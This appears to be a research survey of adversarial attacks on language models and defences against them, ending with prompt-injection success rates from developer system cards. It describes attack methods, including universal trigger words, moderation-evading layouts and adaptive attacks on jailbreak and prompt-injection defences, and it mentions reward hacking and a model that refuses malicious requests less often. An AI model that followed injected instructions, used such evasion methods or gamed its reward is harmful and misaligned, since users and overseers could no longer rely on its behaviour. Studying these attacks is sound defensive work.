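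Across 16 published systems, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but using the worst result from up to five versions gives people more chances to make an ordinary mistake. With a single randomly chosen sentence, people scored 89.2 and the systems averaged about 47.

The errors support the suspicion about word matching. Jia and Liang examined four of the systems. When the attack made one of them fail, its answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. One system also resisted the attack more often when the original paragraph repeated a phrase from the question word for word. The paragraph shared a four-word phrase with the question in 41.5% of the cases where the system resisted the attack, but in only 21.0% of the cases where it failed.

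The system also resisted the attack more often on short questions. An added sentence made by changing one word of a short question has few words in common with that question, so a system that matches words is less likely to choose the sentence. These patterns would be hard to explain if the system had understood each sentence.

### Clues left in the training data

A word swap that fools a classifier on one review might exploit a peculiarity of that review, so words that work on thousands of different texts reveal something more general about the model. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for such words, which they call triggers. Their search builds on HotFlip but averages the gradient over a batch of texts to find words that push the model towards the same wrong answer on all of them.

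One of Wallace and colleagues' targets was SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They added the word "nobody" to the start of the second sentence. On pairs where the second sentence originally followed from the first, the accuracy of the model ESIM fell from 89.5% to 0.03%. The accuracy of another model, which had not been used to find the word, fell from 90.9% to 0.5%.

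The word "championship" also reduced the accuracy of all three tested models to below 1%, even though it doesn't negate anything or make a sentence sound like a contradiction the way "nobody" does.

The explanation lies largely in the dataset. Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI's second sentences by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than chance would predict:

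PMI(word, label) = log [ P(label | word) / P(label) ]

In a hypothetical example, if a third of all pairs are contradictions but 90% of the pairs with "nobody" are, the score is log(0.9 / 0.333), or about 1.0. "Nobody" ranked highest in the actual data. Crowd workers wrote these sentences, and "nobody" is an easy way to contradict a sentence about somebody. A model can therefore learn to associate the word with contradiction without comparing the two sentences.

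Wallace and colleagues then tested this explanation by taking words with high scores for contradiction from the dataset, instead of searching for words that fooled the model. Adding "no" reduced one model's accuracy to 2.26%, and adding "tv" reduced it to 1.45%.

Patterns in the dataset explain less of the attack's success on SQuAD. The attack adds a fake answer, such as "new york" for a "where" question, with other words around it. Some of those words often appear near correct answers in the data, but strings built only from such words worked barely better than the fake answer alone. In a more informative experiment, the researchers cut each question down to its question word. The attack then succeeded every time on "who", "when" and "where" questions, and 96% of the time on "why" questions. The model strongly favored any answer of the right type, such as a place for "where".

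An attack can also work without revealing much about the model. Wallace and colleagues found a short string that made GPT-2 write racist text whatever the user had typed, but they describe the string as nonsensical. Their analysis of why such trigger strings work covers only the SNLI and SQuAD datasets, not GPT-2.

### From single errors to rules

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, wanted to find errors that a developer could understand and fix as a group. Their program generates paraphrases by translating a sentence into other languages and back. It scores each paraphrase x′ of a sentence x by comparing how likely the translation models are to produce x′ with how likely they are to return x itself:

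S(x, x′) = min( 1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x) )

If a paraphrase with a high enough score makes the model give a wrong answer, the program turns the edit into a rule. Changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" might give the rule "replace *what* with *which* before a noun". The program discards rules that often change the meaning or produce nonsense, such as replacing every "what" with "which", which would turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?" It then selects a small set of rules that together cause many different errors, and a person decides which ones to keep.

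The rules were often trivial. Adding a second question mark made a reading-comprehension model fail on 3% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. It answered "How long is the Rhine?" with 1,230 km, but "How long is the Rhine??" with "more than 1,050,000".

On a system that answers questions about pictures, changing "what" to "which" before a noun made 3.9% of correct answers wrong, and changing "color" to "colour" made 2.2% wrong. The system's training questions never began with "which", and Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the questions mostly used American spelling.

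Experts found fewer of these problems than the program did. The researchers asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write rules, and showed them immediately how many errors each rule caused. The experts' rules reversed 3.0% of correct answers about pictures and 3.3% of correct sentiment labels. The program's rules reversed 14.2% and 10.9%, counting only the rules that the same experts accepted as keeping the meaning. On average, the experts accepted 17 of the program's 20 sentiment rules but fewer than 9 of its 20 picture rules, so the program could not reliably detect when a rule changed the meaning.

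A rule shows where a model fails, but the cause may be the training data or the model itself. Arockiaraj and colleagues summarise a 2019 method by Liu and colleagues for telling these apart. The method trains the model on some of the difficult examples and then tests it again. This greatly reduced errors involving negation, which suggests that the original data had too few examples of it. It made little difference to errors caused by misspellings, which suggests that the model itself is limited.

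### Are adversarial examples bugs or features?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that a model which fails under attack may have learned something true about its data that people don't notice, rather than something wrong. The research was on images, not text.

A feature, in their terms, is any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an animal in a picture looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to average zero:

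- f is useful if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that it goes with the correct label on average.
- f is robustly useful if E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, so that it still does after the attacker has made the worst allowed change δ.

A feature that is useful but not robustly useful helps a classifier label ordinary images but fails under attack. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so the classifier will use such features along with the robust ones, and an attacker only has to change the non-robust features to fool it.

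To show that these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and chose a wrong label for each. They altered each image very slightly so that an ordinary classifier would give it that label, then stored it with the wrong label. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, like dogs marked as cats. The researchers then trained a new classifier on this dataset and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

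The new classifier learned something useful from the alterations, which it should not have done if they were meaningless noise. When the wrong labels were random, it got 63.3% of the normal test images right, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned from the visible shapes would call every dog a cat. The new classifier still got 43.7% right, where guessing would give 10%.

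This would also explain why attacks transfer. Two models trained on similar data are likely to find the same useful features, so changing those features can fool both.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, and that another researcher had built some that don't use these features. The features may also have some meaning to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the debate, describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give an adversarial image. For most of the images tested, they did well above chance.

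The argument partly holds for text. The word "nobody" fits the definition quite well, because it predicts a label in SNLI and an attacker can add it to any sentence. Unlike a faint pattern of pixels, it is a word people can read, so they can ask why it predicts the label. The reason is probably how crowd workers wrote the sentences, in which case the word wouldn't help with sentence pairs from elsewhere. The image experiments tested models on images from the same dataset, so they don't rule out that some of those features are also peculiar to the dataset.

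Other failures on text look more like ordinary bugs. If "colour" hardly appears in the training questions, it can't have been a useful clue there. More likely, the model never learned how to treat the word. The same may be true of misspellings such as HotFlip's "mooP". Researchers could test this directly by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment with text, training a new model on altered, relabelled sentences and checking whether it learns to classify normal ones.

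There is also a rival explanation for the image results. In Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, the cause is the way a network stores features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, but the features then overlap slightly. If a target feature overlaps with other features by ε₁, ε₂ and so on, and an attacker raises those features by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the target changes by

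δ₁ε₁ + δ₂ε₂ + … + δₘεₘ

If 100 other features each overlap with the target feature by 0.05 and each increase by 0.1, each one adds only 0.005 to the target feature, but together they add 0.5. Ordinary inputs rarely make all these small effects push in the same direction, but an attacker can design an input that does.

Gorton and Lewis tested small networks that had 20 hidden units for 100 features. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In a larger image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly.

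They note that researchers still don't agree on what causes adversarial examples. If their own explanation also applies to text, a word that changes a model's answer might only interfere with the features that matter, rather than being a clue the model learned from its data. Wallace and colleagues' diagnosis therefore depends on their comparison with the dataset.

### Information that never reaches the model

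In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) tested 13 content moderation systems, including commercial services and open models built for moderation. They produced harmful messages that more than 86% of human readers recognised, but the systems detected fewer than 1% of them.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the systems receive text. People reading a page notice how the words look and where they are placed. The systems work mainly on a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which preserves only part of that information. In SNLI the models relied on a misleading clue, whereas these systems lack information that human readers use, and more examples in the same format may not make up for it.

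The researchers chose layouts that people could read easily and then searched for ones that got past each system. The detection rate of under 1% is for messages selected to escape detection, so it doesn't measure how often the systems miss ordinary harmful posts.

### How common and how important are the failures?

A successful attack proves that a model can fail, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails. A good search might find a failure in a model that is wrong once in a million texts as well as in one that is wrong once in ten. Jia and Liang added sentences that wouldn't appear in a real encyclopedia article, such as one about the NBC division of Central Park, so their result doesn't show how often the systems they tested misled actual users.

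*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) offers a more systematic approach called CheckList. The tester lists abilities the task needs, such as handling negation or typos, and writes many test cases for each. Some are simple sentences with a known answer. Others change a sentence in a way that should either leave the model's answer the same or move it in a known direction. A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" can produce hundreds of sentences, and the tester reports the share the model gets wrong.

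The researchers tested three commercial sentiment services in November 2019, along with BERT and a later variant, RoBERTa. These are some of the failure rates, in percent:

| What the test checks | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | "thanks" becomes "thakns" | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Different place name | "San Jose" becomes "Denver" | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
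| Change of opinion | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

BERT and RoBERTa differed much more on negation at the end of a sentence than their scores of 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard sentiment test suggested. The table also shows that a random typo caused far fewer errors than an ordinary "but it wasn't", even though attackers favour typos.

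BERT failed 94.6% of the tests on short neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian," but that failure rate may reflect the choice of labels more than a poor grasp of English. BERT's training data contained only positive and negative examples, so the researchers had to count an uncertain prediction as neutral.

CheckList also doesn't fully answer the objection, because its rates apply to sentences that the tester wrote. Estimating how many real texts a model gets wrong also requires knowing how often people write sentences like those. If one review in 1,000 ends with a negation like the one in the table, a model that always fails on such negations misreads that one review. If 200 reviews in 1,000 contain a typo and the model fails on 10% of those, it misreads 20. How much those errors matter depends on what someone uses the labels for.

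CheckList makes testing more thorough. In one user study, people who worked with language models found almost three times as many bugs with it as others did without it. In another, the team behind a commercial sentiment model found new bugs even though they had already tested the model extensively. But testers can only write tests for problems they think of, and the 26 experts in the 2018 study missed most of what the automated search found. A developer can use an attack to discover that a second question mark changes the answer, then add a test to the checklist to measure how often this happens.

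## Whether training on attacks makes models more robust

A developer who finds that a second question mark changes a model's answers can add questions with two question marks to the training data. This is a simple form of adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to handle them correctly. Adversarial training usually helps against the attack used to create the examples. It is harder to determine whether it also helps against other attacks and whether the model stays as good at its normal job.

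### The objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss low on average:

min over θ of E[ L(f_θ(x), y) ]

Here x is a training text, y is its correct label, f_θ is the model, L is the loss, and E means the average over all training texts. Adversarial training replaces each text with the worst version of it that an attacker could make:

min over θ of E[ max over permitted δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

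The perturbation δ is allowed if it stays within the attacker's limit, such as one synonym swap. For text, x + δ means either the edited text or its embeddings with added noise.

Suppose a review contains the phrase "a good film", and the attacker may replace "good" with "fine" or "decent". The model's loss is 0.1 on the original, 0.9 on the version with "fine" and 0.2 on the version with "decent". Adversarial training lowers the 0.9, while ordinary training works only on the 0.1, which is already low. Once the 0.9 has fallen, "decent" may give the highest loss, so the search for the worst version has to start again with the updated model.

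The formula also shows how adversarial training can go wrong. If the search for the worst version is weak, the model trains only on easy cases. If the permitted set leaves out something real attackers do, the model never trains on it. And if the set includes an edit that changes the correct label, such as replacing "good" with "bad", training teaches the model to give a wrong answer.

### Three ways to approximate the worst case

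Developers approximate the maximum because finding the true one for every text at every training step would take far too long. At TextFooler's rate of 1,134 queries per IMDB review, attacking 10,000 reviews once would take over 11 million queries, and training changes the model after every small batch.

The simplest way to train on attacks is to attack a normally trained model once, give the resulting texts their correct labels, and add them to the training data. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, call this the most common approach for language. Its weakness is that the added texts were the worst cases for the original model and may be easy for the model trained on them.

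A second approach generates new attacked texts as the model changes during training. HotFlip is fast enough for this, especially if it makes only one swap per text instead of searching for the best combination of swaps.

The third approach perturbs the embeddings and never produces a readable text. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a small random δ and repeats this step:

δ_new = Proj( δ + α · g / ‖g‖ )

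Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding, ‖g‖ is its length, and α is the step size. Proj shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer than that.

In the earlier toy example, "good" had the embedding (1.0, 0.2) and the gradient was (0.5, −1.0), which has length 1.12. Dividing the gradient by its length gives (0.45, −0.89). If δ starts at zero, α is 0.3 and ε is 0.2, the step has length 0.3, which is over the limit of 0.2, so the projection shortens it to (0.09, −0.18). The model then trains on the point (1.09, 0.02) as if it were a word's embedding, although it probably isn't one.

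FreeLB is a version of PGD for language models. The backward pass in each PGD step can also compute the gradients for the model's parameters with little extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients over all the steps and then updates the model once, so it trains on several perturbations of each text instead of only the last.

Embedding methods are fast, but Raina and colleagues note that researchers have blamed their limited success on perturbations that don't resemble real attacks on text. One remedy, ASCC, allows only weighted averages of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. In the toy example, the model could train on a point between "good", "fine" and "decent", but not on one in a random direction.

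Raina and colleagues compared these methods on short movie reviews, using DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT. The table gives the percentage of reviews the model labelled correctly.

| Training method | No attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0 | 17.8 | 20.1 |
| Adding DeepWordBug examples | 87.1 | 22.4 | 37.4 |
| PGD | 88.2 | 19.9 | 26.1 |
| FreeLB | 88.7 | 19.5 | 24.5 |
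| ASCC | 87.8 | 15.1 | 26.8 |

Adding examples from DeepWordBug, which makes typos, to the training data nearly doubled accuracy against DeepWordBug but raised accuracy against TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, by less than five points. ASCC, the method designed around synonyms, did slightly worse against TextFooler than ordinary training did. No method brought accuracy under attack close to the accuracy on unattacked reviews.

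### Training against several attacks at once

If training on typos mainly protects against typos, a developer could train on several kinds of attack together. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* on a retriever, a reranker and a reward model, all of which score texts. The retriever finds documents that match a query. The slower reranker reads the query together with each document and puts the retriever's results in a better order. The reward model is a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

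Success is easy to define because these models output scores. For a reward model, the attacker edits an answer that people rejected, and succeeds if the edited answer scores higher than the one they preferred. For the other two models, the attacker edits an irrelevant passage and succeeds if that passage ranks first.

The researchers used three attacks that edit the text step by step. The first makes crude changes, such as typos and duplicated words. The second uses HotFlip. The third uses a masked language model, which predicts missing words from their context, to generate replacements that fit the sentence. Each attack examined 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps.

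They also inserted new text. In sentence injection, the program adds an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement, to a good answer or a relevant passage, and the attack succeeds if the score rises at all. In query injection, it copies the search query into an irrelevant passage to try to move it to the top.

For the crude edits, HotFlip swaps and injected sentences, training added a penalty whenever the altered text x′ scored higher than the original x:

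penalty = w · max( 0, s(x′) − s(x) )²

Here s is the model's score and w sets how strongly the penalty counts. If the original scores 2.0 and the altered text scores 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w. If the altered text scores 1.8, there is no penalty. Only increases are penalized because a typo or a stray advertisement should never make a text better. Combined training used these penalties, a similar one for query injection, and PGD.

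The table shows attack success rates in percent, before and after combined training at medium strength.

| Attack | Reward model | Reranker | Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude edits | 93.3 → 62.7 | 94.2 → 80.8 | 99.7 → 93.5 |
| HotFlip swaps | 95.3 → 64.7 | 97.9 → 94.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Masked-language-model swaps | 99.3 → 97.0 | 93.8 → 92.4 | 100 → 100 |
| Sentence injection | 2.33 → 0.03 | 21.1 → 0.32 | 31.2 → 10.4 |
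| Query injection | not tested | 3.08 → 0.03 | 4.31 → 1.28 |

Success rates alone understate the benefit of training on attacks, because the search was so long that it nearly always found a successful attack. On the reward model, the average number of steps for HotFlip rose from 93.8 to 272 after this training. Part of that rise comes from failed attacks, which Tamber and colleagues recorded as 512 steps. Successful attacks alone took about 141 steps on average, up from about 73.

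Combined training didn't include swaps proposed by the masked language model, so they test whether the robustness transfers. After training, the attack took an average of 83.1 steps, up from 48.6, but still worked 97% of the time. Stronger training helped a little more. Training a reward model only on HotFlip swaps at high strength cut HotFlip's success rate to 42.0%, but the masked-language-model swaps still succeeded 89.7% of the time.

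That last attack may be somewhat less dangerous than it looks. The search limited the number of steps but apparently didn't require the text to keep its meaning. In one example, the query is whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the irrelevant passage is about trees. After 113 swaps, the passage was about "craving coffee" and "muscle mass", and it ranked first. It still doesn't answer the question, but it's less irrelevant than before. Some of the rejected answers may similarly have changed in quality during the search.

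Training on word swaps did not reliably protect the reranker against injected text. Sentence injection succeeded 21.1% of the time against the ordinary reranker, compared with 21.8% after training on HotFlip swaps, 23.0% after training on crude edits and 20.1% after training with PGD. Training on injected sentences and queries lowered the rate to 0.20%, but it made the reranker easier to attack with HotFlip, which then succeeded every time and needed about 52 steps instead of 62.

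For the reward model, by contrast, training on injected sentences alone also gave some protection against edits, raising the average number of steps for crude edits from 97.9 to 163. Protection against one attack can therefore transfer to another, but a developer can't predict this from the type of attack and has to measure it for each model.

Larger models aren't necessarily more robust. Tamber and colleagues tested a family of strong reward models that, as far as they knew, had no adversarial training. HotFlip attacks succeeded 86.3% of the time against the version with 1 billion parameters, 68.3% against the 3-billion version and 88.0% against the 8-billion version. Sentence injection worked best on the largest version.

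### Effects on ordinary performance

Developers often worry that making a model more robust will make it worse at its normal task. In the comparison by Raina and colleagues, every kind of adversarial training lowered accuracy on unattacked reviews, though by less than two points.

Tamber and colleagues found that adversarial training did not consistently worsen ordinary performance. On standard search tests, where a perfect ranking scores 100, combined training raised the retriever's average from 57.0 to 57.7 and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.4. The reward model's accuracy at predicting people's preferences fell from 63.3% to 62.9%, but that of a larger one with 8 billion parameters rose from 66.9% to 67.8%. Training with PGD alone raised the retriever's average to 58.1, which suggests that training with small amounts of noise can help even when no one attacks the model.

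The more practical benefit may be in training chat models. When a chat model learns to produce answers that its reward model overrates, researchers call it reward hacking. To limit this, developers usually maximise

E[ reward ] − β · KL( new model ‖ original model )

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from those of the original. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. A higher β penalizes drift more.

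Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this way, once with an ordinary reward model and once with a robust one that had received combined training. The chat model trained with the robust reward model drifted less. The researchers then used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to compare the two chat models' answers. With β at 0.02, it chose the answer from the model trained with the robust reward model 46.1% of the time and the other model's answer 39.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. With β at 0.01, the split was 46.3% to 42.6%.

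Both differences are statistically significant but small. They fit the explanation that the robust reward model reduced reward hacking, although nobody counted the hacked answers. The judge was also a language model, and might give high ratings to answers that people wouldn't prefer.

### When a model only looks robust

A defence can seem to work because the attack used to test it searched too little. Tamber and colleagues attacked a retriever that they had trained heavily on crude edits. With a short search of up to 128 steps, the success rate was 9.28%, compared with 72.16% for the ordinary retriever. With the full search of 512 steps and more candidates per step, the success rate rose to 78.01%, compared with 99.66% for the ordinary retriever.

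Raina and colleagues describe a subtler way to get a flattering result. A classifier first gives each label a raw score l, called a logit, and then turns the logits into confidences:

P(label c) = exp( l_c / T ) / Σ exp( l_i / T )

The temperature T is normally 1. Lowering it makes the model more confident without changing which label comes first.

Suppose a review has a logit of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". At a temperature of 1, the classifier is 88.1% confident. If an attacker swaps a word and the first logit falls to 1.5, the confidence falls to 81.8%, so the attacker knows to keep the swap. At a temperature of 0.1, the same change in the logits only lowers the confidence from 99.9999998% to 99.99997%, a difference that rounding can easily hide. An attack like TextFooler, which ranks words by their effect on confidence, then has almost no information to rank them by.

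When Raina and colleagues did this to the ordinary DeBERTa model, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. The model still gave every text the same label as before, so every adversarial example still existed, but the attack found fewer of them.

They then tested an attacker who can see the logits. This attacker uses a set of texts with known labels to choose a temperature that makes the confidences realistic again, searches for adversarial examples on this recalibrated copy of the model, and sends them to the original. Accuracy under TextFooler fell back to 17.8%.

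Adversarial training can accidentally make a model overconfident. One published method, Danskin's Descent Direction, seemed to raise accuracy under the TextFooler attack to 56.5%, but recalibrating the model reduced it to 18.4%. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the step that rescales the gradients used to update the model. When they added this step to PGD training, apparent accuracy rose to 58.0% but fell to 17.7% after recalibration.

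They recommend recalibrating a model in every test of robustness. They also found that training at a very high temperature gives a smaller gain that remains after recalibration. The high temperature squeezes the model's confidences together, so the model has to push its logits further apart to lower its loss. An attacker then has to shift the logits more to change the prediction. With T = 200 during training, accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 26.8% after recalibration, compared with 18.8% for the same method at normal temperature. Accuracy on unattacked reviews fell by one point, to 87.6%.

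The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had similar problems, though all of them were meant to resist small numerical changes to the input, not edits to text. One defence keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can then switch many signals on or off, so the gradient is no longer a useful guide to which changes will fool the model. As with overconfidence, this makes adversarial inputs harder to find but doesn't remove them. When gradients are useless, an attacker can often do better with a method that uses only the model's scores.

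Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with a new defence were less robust than adversarial training alone, although their developers had claimed that the two together were stronger than either one. The new defence had weakened the attack used in training, so the model was trained on examples that were too easy.

They also conclude that nobody can fully automate a good adaptive attack, because someone has to work out which part of each defence to target. Many developers had instead tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. A follow-up for language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), describes attacks that got past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The success rate was above 90% for most of these defences, although most of the original evaluations had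 reported rates near zero.

### People as the attackers

Automated attacks only make the kinds of changes that someone has programmed. People can think of others, so some researchers pay crowd workers to write texts that fool a model, then train the model on those texts. The workers write from scratch instead of changing an existing text, so the limit on δ doesn't apply.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019), a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, was an early example. Writers produced its examples in three rounds, trying to beat a better model each time. The models became more robust from round to round, and training on the new data gave the best results at the time on existing tests of the same task.

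A comparison like this doesn't show whether trying to fool a model produced better data, or whether more data of any kind would have helped as much. To find out, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised study, reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. Over seven months, 741 crowd workers wrote questions about the openings of Wikipedia articles. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of three groups. Two groups tried to fool a model, either BERT or a similar model called ELECTRA, while the third wrote questions without a model.

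Everyone worked from the same passages and received 75 cents for five questions. Those facing a model earned another 15 cents for each question the model got wrong. The researchers then trained new models on equal numbers of questions from the adversarial and ordinary groups, about 11,300 of each in the comparison with BERT.

On three test sets that earlier researchers had written to fool models, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 6 to 9 percentage points more often when trained on questions that fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary questions.

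On most other tests, BERT did worse after training on questions that had fooled it than after training on ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on 12 datasets from different sources, including news, trivia and textbooks. Ordinary questions led to significantly better results on nine of them, and on six the gap was more than 10 points. On a set of biomedical questions, BERT got 35.1% exactly right after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on the ones that had fooled it. One exception was DROP, a dataset whose creators had also built it adversarially.

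This is probably because workers learned what the model was bad at and kept asking about it. In samples of 100 questions from each source, 7 of the ordinary questions required reasoning about numbers, compared with 11 of those that fooled BERT and 18 of those picked at random from all the questions written to try to fool it. BERT seems to have been good at dates, and the test set of questions that fooled it had only 50 beginning with "when", compared with 148 in the ordinary set. Training on such data gives a model more hard questions but fewer of the easy ones that other people ask.

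Models also usually did better when trained on a random selection of the adversarial group's questions than when trained only on the ones that fooled the model, so discarding the unsuccessful questions seems to be a mistake. Adding the adversarial questions to an existing dataset, instead of using them alone, reduced the harm on some tests.

Kaushik and colleagues kept the model fixed, so the workers could keep exploiting the same weaknesses. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, instead ran 20 rounds and improved the model between them, using the same task as *Adversarial NLI*. Once the model learns to handle numbers, for example, workers have to find another weakness, so over many rounds the data should cover more of the task.

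Models trained on this data made 26% fewer errors on a test set chosen by experts than models trained on non-adversarial data. The sentences were also more varied and contained fewer accidental clues like "nobody". This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the task, the number of rounds and the test were all different. The new result suggests that human attacks are more useful if they continue for a long time against a model that keeps changing. The study used only a small set of starting paragraphs, so it doesn't show how well the method works across many subjects.

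### Proving that no attack exists

Testing can show that particular attacks fail, but a better attack may still succeed. Certified robustness avoids this problem by proving, for a given text x, that the model's label stays the same for every permitted change:

f(x′) = f(x) for every permitted x′

Checking each version separately is rarely possible. If a sentence has ten words and each can stay unchanged or be replaced by one of five permitted substitutes, there are 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million. At 1,000 versions per second, checking them all would take almost 17 hours for one sentence.

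The worst case is easy to find for a very simple classifier, such as one that gives every word a score, adds the scores, and labels the text positive if the total is above zero. Choosing the lowest-scoring option for each word gives the lowest possible total. This requires looking up 60 scores instead of testing 60 million sentences. If that total is still above zero, no combination of swaps can change the label.

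In a neural network the words interact, so this shortcut isn't exact. One method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest values each unit could take, then passes these ranges from layer to layer. The correct label is certified if its lowest possible score is above the highest possible score for any other label.

The ranges are often much too wide. For example, two units might always equal each other, with values between 0 and 1. Their difference is then always 0, but a method that tracks only each unit's range has to allow for anything from −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate over many layers, until the method can't certify a text even if no attack on it exists. Developers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, though this tends to make the network less accurate.

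Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, because it needs only the labels the classifier outputs. It makes many copies of the text, randomly replaces words in each with words from their synonym lists, and takes a majority vote on the label. A word and its synonym have many substitutes in common, so if an attacker swaps one for the other, the random copies look much the same and the vote can't change much.

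For example, suppose 90% of the copies get the label "positive", and each word the attacker changes leaves at least 90% of the random choices for that word unaffected. After four changes, at least 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the copies are unaffected. The attacker can change the labels of at most the other 34%, so "positive" keeps at least 56% of the vote and the label doesn't change. After five changes, the guaranteed share is only 49%, and the proof fails. Because the vote uses a random sample of copies, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

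All these proofs apply only to the changes someone has listed. A certificate against synonym swaps doesn't cover misspellings or added sentences, and Tamber and colleagues' reranker shows that protection against one kind of change can give little protection against another. A certificate also doesn't verify that the listed words are synonyms. If the list for "kid" includes "girl", it may guarantee that the model gives the same answer when the answer should change. A model can also be certified if it gives the same wrong label for every listed change.

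The difficulty is even greater for chat models, because an attacker can write almost anything into an email or a web page. Nobody has a list of permitted changes that covers all of it.

### Prompt injection in the developers' own tests

Without proofs, users of chat models depend on tests. Much of the current evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives unusually detailed figures for prompt injection in its system cards. Some tests cover the model alone, and others include safeguards around it, such as programs that monitor its activity for attacks.

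How often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

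If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 86% of the time. The measured rate rose much more slowly, which suggests that some test situations were easy to attack and others very hard. A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an attacker who can keep trying will succeed.

Later models resisted attacks better. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as it used a web browser succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Those figures, from May 2026, are for the model reasoning at length before it acted. The earlier Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 50.7% without safeguards. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks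 in 129 browser scenarios.

A test by the security company Gray Swan allows some comparison between developers. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives these rates of success within 15 attempts:

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
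| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

Schneier adds that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. It also reports that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances, and refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the company's coding and computer-use tests. Resisting instructions hidden in a web page is evidently a different skill from refusing a user's harmful request.

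Companies' figures are harder to compare when each company runs its own tests. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 reported resistance only in connectors, which link the model to other services, and only to attacks the company already knew about. Testing against known attacks is weaker than testing against adaptive ones.

Anthropic tested its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 against adaptive attackers, mostly without extra safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that in coding and computer use, Haiku 5.5 resisted these attackers about as well as the company's most advanced models. On the separate Gray Swan test, it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in operating a computer through the graphical interface.

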